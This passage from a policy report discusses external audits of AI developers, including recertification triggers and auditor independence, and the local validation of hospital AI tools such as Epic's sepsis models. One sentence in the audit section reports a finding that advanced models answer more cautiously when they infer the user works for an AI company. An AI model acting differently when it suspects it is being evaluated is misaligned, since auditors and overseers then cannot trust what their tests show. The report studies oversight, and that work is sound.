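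Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the upper two levels.

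The proposal makes each finding depend on stated assumptions. The following examples illustrate how this could work.

| Claim | Regular check | Events that should trigger recertification |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff can stop a release | Yearly interviews and a review of past decisions | A reorganisation of the safety team; a release despite their objection |
| The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | An audit of the tests at each major release | A more capable version; new tools; a better elicitation method |
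| Filters run on every platform | Automated test requests every hour | A test request that gets through; a new platform |
| Only approved staff can copy the model's weights | Daily automated checks of permissions and a yearly attempt to break in | Unexplained access; a move to new computers |

As in Srivastava's scheme, an auditor should recertify a finding when one of its assumptions fails or after a fixed period, such as a year. Until the auditor does, the company should stop relying on the finding in public statements and in decisions to expand a model's use.

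The company could be required to tell the auditor about every event on an agreed list, and the auditor would decide whether to run a brief check or repeat the whole test. The company should not decide which changes are important enough to report, since that would bring back the discretion that weakened New York's law. For small, frequent updates, automated tests could compare each version with the last one that had a full audit, and the auditor would get involved only if the difference passed an agreed limit.

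The same rules would have improved New York's bias audits. A new version of a hiring tool, or a new cut-off score for interviews, would have required a new calculation at once. A renewed audit that used only the previous year's data would not have counted.

Models may respond differently to different people, so an auditor's automated test requests should look as if they come from ordinary customers. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce reported that advanced models tended to give more cautious answers when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

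### Too few auditors, and clients who pay them

Latham & Watkins expect few auditors to qualify under the Illinois requirements at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or be too close to the developers. Krywko reports that there is still no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, although the Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards".

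The number of auditors needed may be modest. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan for internal auditors allows 280 days of work to audit a developer's cyber tests, filters and incident response. Auditing ten developers would take 2,800 days, or about 13 people working full time for a year. If each developer released three major models a year and the auditors repeated the work on tests and filters for each model, they would need about 31 people. A complete audit would require more.

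Skilled auditors are harder to find than a simple count of auditors would indicate. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can judge that person's work. These experts can often work for a developer instead. By the time the Carnegie study came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had gone to work for a California state agency, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

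New York's bias audits are simpler, but the market for them is also concentrated. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. One auditor said tools had "passed" various standards, even when data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

An auditor may be lenient because it wants the client to hire it again. Illinois prohibits fees that depend on the result, but its audit provisions do not stop a developer from choosing a more lenient auditor the next year. The risk is greater if a few large developers provide most of an auditor's income. Auditors who work inside a company for months may also come to see its staff as friends, which the legal scholar Lilian Edwards described to Krywko as a recipe for "cultural capture".

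Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose a separate body that would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, but these measures would restrict auditors as well as create work for them.

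A shortage of auditors is a reason to use their time carefully, but not to delay requiring audits. New York City's law created a market for bias auditors by requiring bias audits, and Illinois has given companies and auditors about 18 months to prepare. Automated monitoring could handle the frequent checks, leaving auditors to examine major releases, serious incidents and the monitoring itself.

Illinois could make auditors more independent by choosing them itself and paying them from a levy on developers, similar to the fees it will collect to cover its own costs. Developers would have less say over who sees their secrets, so the state would need strict security rules. It would also need staff who can recognise a good auditor and who ask for technical help when they need it, since New York City's department seldom asked for help when it needed it.

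## Hospitals that must check AI tools locally

Like the New York employers that use hiring software, most hospitals buy AI tools from other companies. They usually cannot inspect or retrain the models. The vendor may have tested a tool thoroughly, but on patients and records from other places, so the hospital has to check whether it works on its own wards.

### Why a tool that works elsewhere can fail

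The same tool can be much less useful at a hospital where fewer patients have the condition it looks for. Suppose a tool catches 60 per cent of patients with an infection and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have the infection, the tool raises 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 40 per cent of its alerts are correct. If 20 have it, the tool raises 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 11 per cent are correct.

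The tool may also make more mistakes with some kinds of patient. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* gives the example of a tool built mainly on data from younger, healthier people, which may do worse with older patients. The Joint Commission is the largest accreditor of US healthcare organisations. CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, is a membership group that includes health systems, technology companies and patient advocates.

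Hospitals also keep records differently. A model that relies on a blood test will have less data at a hospital where the laboratory is slow to return results.

A tool that passes a local test can still get worse later, a problem hospital staff call drift. This can happen when the mix of patients changes, a department starts recording something in a new way, or the vendor updates the software. Parker, Economou and Silcox (2024) found in *AI Governance in Health Systems* that vendors and hospitals often disagreed about which updates were substantial enough to announce. Some updates added AI to products that had none.

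### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software in which many US hospitals keep their patient records. In 2018 it released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Early warning is valuable because treatment is urgent. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

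In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, an independent test of the model. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

The team used the AUROC to measure how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63.

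A hospital also has to choose the score at which the model raises an alert. At the threshold the Michigan team examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model from three sites. The review combined three outside studies of the model and found an average of 0.65. Results differed between hospitals far more than chance could explain, so the average was a poor guide to how the model performed at any one of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to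 0.83 across outside tests, and the lowest of these is slightly worse than guessing.

Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so the model could score well in a test without giving the doctor any new information. Wong, Currey and colleagues also think Epic may have compared the predictions with a poor measure of who really had sepsis.

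### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and Epic can tune it to a hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the study.

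| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

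The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

The difference in thresholds is the best argument for local testing, because neither hospital could have worked out the right setting from the other's results. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases with MetroHealth's threshold of 35, and MetroHealth's staff would have received many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14.

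Wong and colleagues suggest that the model did better at Emory and MetroHealth partly because more of their patients already had sepsis when they arrived. Sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict, and Michigan and Oregon, which treat more complex patients, had more of it.

The 60 per cent figure also overstates the share of sepsis cases in which the model gave a usable warning. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all cases at Michigan. The model therefore gave a usable warning in about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases (60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent). The missed cases may matter less than their number suggests, since doctors often recognise sepsis in people who arrive very ill.

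False alarms remain a burden. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

A model already in use is also harder to test because its alerts may affect the outcomes used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered certain tests and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order them. A false alarm could then be counted as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates in the study did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. But any hospital that monitors an alert system faces the same problem, and there is no standard solution.

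The study did not test whether the model saved lives, or how well it works at a hospital that skips the tuning. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan test and almost three years after Epic released a replacement.

### Which hospitals test their tools

In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues published a national study in *Health Affairs* based on the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65 per cent of hospitals, 1,696 in all, used predictive models connected to their patient records (MedTech Dive). Of these, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

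Hospitals were more likely to test their predictive models if they had developed their own, made healthy profits or belonged to a larger health system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals using a model from their record-system vendor were less likely to test it. These hospitals may need local tests most, because nobody on their staff helped build the model. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all.

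Nong's team suggested that some hospitals don't test AI tools because testing costs money, requires technical skill and brings no financial reward. Some may also underestimate the possible harm or believe that nobody requires them to test (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

The 2024 round of the same survey shows some improvement. By then 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive models, and more of those hospitals were testing most or all of their models.

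| Share of hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested most or all of them for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all of them for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |

Nong's figures are close to the rows for "most or all", so comparing them with the higher percentages for "at least a few" would wrongly suggest that testing has risen sharply. The hospitals also reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited took part in 2024. The survey normally went to the chief information officer or someone equally well informed, yet 15 per cent of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy and 21 per cent did not know whether it tested for bias. A hospital is unlikely to be acting on test results if someone in that position does not know whether it tests.

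Hospitals are also adopting generative AI, which is harder to test than predictive tools. A hospital can check a sepsis prediction against what happened to the patient, but someone has to read a drafted medical note to find its mistakes. In 2024, 31.5 per cent of US hospitals used generative AI within their record systems and another 24.7 per cent planned to within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review).

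### Duke Health's oversight programme

Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has one of the best-documented programmes for checking AI tools. The programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, was following 52 algorithms in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

The programme starts with an inventory. Duke requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple formulas that doctors have agreed on (Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*). Other hospitals have found that they lacked such a list. Parker and colleagues recount that the need for one became clear when California's attorney general began asking hospital chief executives for their inventories in 2022.

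A committee reviews and approves the algorithms, with subcommittees for regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Its members have included doctors, statisticians, and leaders from nursing and hospital technology. Each algorithm goes through four phases:

1. The team that wants to use it tests it on past patients.
2. In a "silent evaluation", the algorithm runs on current patients but staff do not see its output.
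3. Staff use it in care on a limited scale, to show whether it helps.
4. The hospital puts it into general use and continues to monitor it.

The silent phase doesn't put patients at risk, and it can reveal problems that don't appear in old data, such as a test result that reaches the model too late. It has to come before staff depend on the tool. The four systems in the sepsis study could not run both versions silently side by side because they needed one version for patient care.

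The programme's director, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, says Duke does not go ahead with a tool that creates more risk than benefit (Duke University's *Duke’s Human Approach to AI in Health Care*). It is less clear what would make the committee withdraw a tool already in use. *AEGIS*, a proposal for automated monitoring, describes Duke's method as periodic human review and notes that Duke's framework does not specify how to detect drift.

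AEGIS uses two kinds of threshold. A new version of a model must stay above a minimum level of safety, and AEGIS also compares it with a fixed earlier result to help catch a gradual decline. In a trial with sepsis data, the sixth version received only conditional approval because data from different sites had diverged. The seventh went to clinicians for review because it had fallen below the fixed result.

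Economou-Zavlanos also co-wrote Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, which advises hospitals in general. It recommends that each tool, including any supplied by a vendor, have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology. Separate staff should oversee both owners, and the hospital should have a plan to pause or remove the tool in an emergency.

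Parker and colleagues found that in some hospitals the manager who paid for an AI tool could order its removal, while in others a central committee or senior executives made that decision. A manager who chose and paid for a tool may be slow to admit that it does not work.

Records of removals are scarce. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes another large health system that had deployed AI tools ten times, retired two and decided against one. The paper uses "retired" for tools the hospital no longer needed, not tools it removed for poor performance, so the decision against one tool is better evidence of the reviewers' influence than the two retirements.

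Duke does not give staff hours or costs in its 2022 account or on its current programme page. As a rough illustration, if each of 52 algorithms needed one day of checks every quarter and five days for a yearly review, the work would take 468 days a year, or slightly more than two full-time staff, without counting reviews of new tools. Some of the health systems that Parker and colleagues studied had one to three people for all of this work, and the researchers heard that hospitals could not continue to rely on volunteers.

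### Updates the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some hospital AI tools as medical devices. A company normally needs the agency's permission before significantly changing a device, which is awkward if it wants to retrain its software regularly. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later.

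In a plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If it later makes one of these changes and follows the plan, it does not have to apply again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new machines if the new version still finds at least 92 per cent of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. The plan would not let the company add a feature that looks for tumours. Plans can also let a company adapt a device to individual hospitals.

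Like validity periods and triggers for test results, these plans make the company decide in advance what evidence each change will require. But the FDA approves the method before the results exist, and the test images may come from patients unlike those at a particular hospital. A hospital that receives an approved update therefore still needs to know that the software has changed and to run its own check.

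Many tools never go through this process. Joyce and colleagues explain that the FDA has no authority over many AI systems that handle administration or write documents, and that some of these fall outside federal regulation altogether.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission and CHAI published voluntary guidance in September 2025 that applies to all AI tools, whether or not the FDA regulates them. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the vendor before buying a tool how it was tested and whether the vendor will test or tune it on patients like the hospital's own. The contract should settle who monitors the tool afterwards. Hospitals should check tools that influence treatment more often than those that help with paperwork, and vendors should tell them about updates that might call for an extra check.

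The guidance sets no numerical thresholds or fixed intervals, so that hospitals of any size can follow it. A small hospital gets a sensible list of questions but little help deciding whether an AUROC of 0.82 is good enough.

The Joint Commission and CHAI also want hospitals to report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation, which could spot patterns across hospitals. Such reports depend on someone noticing that AI was involved. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but Joyce and colleagues point out that they seldom know a hospital is using AI tools. Some hospitals ask an AI specialist to review every safety report that might involve AI.

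In June 2026, the Joint Commission began certifying healthcare organisations for responsible use of AI. It examines how an organisation governs and monitors its AI tools but does not certify the tools themselves (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to be certified. The announcement describes the network's oversight, training and monitoring but gives no figures on how well its tools perform. The certificate is useful evidence about the organisation, but a certified hospital could still have set its sepsis alerts at the wrong threshold.

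### Shared tests and local evidence

Small hospitals could save money by sharing testing. Dandelion Health, for example, has used money from a charitable foundation to offer free tests of certain health AI tools. A shared service can employ specialists, compare competing products on the same patients and publish the results before hospitals buy. Hundreds of hospitals might have learned of problems with Epic's first sepsis model from a single early independent test.

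A hospital cannot learn from a shared test which alert threshold to use, how quickly its laboratory will supply the data or whether its nurses will have time to respond. But a small hospital may not learn much from its own patients either. Suppose it has 40 sepsis cases in a year and the model detects 24 of them, or 60 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 75 per cent. Michigan had 1,345 cases in the study, which narrowed the range to between 57 and 62 per cent. The small hospital would need more than 30 years to collect that many.

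The sepsis study suggests a way to combine the two. The four health systems used the same definitions and methods, but each analysed its own patients and shared only the results. A group of small hospitals could do this with software and advice from a larger partner. Each could see whether it differed sharply from the others, and together they would have enough cases to detect a moderate decline. The hospitals would have to be reasonably similar, because an average across very different ones would hide local failures.

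Every hospital would still need some local checks. Before clinicians start using a tool, staff could run it silently for a few weeks to confirm that it receives the right data and to count the alerts it would raise. They could repeat this after each major update and review any missed cases they learn about. These checks take much less expertise than a full validation and would catch the most obvious faults. A hospital that cannot do them could require the vendor to do so under the contract, or leave the tool switched off.
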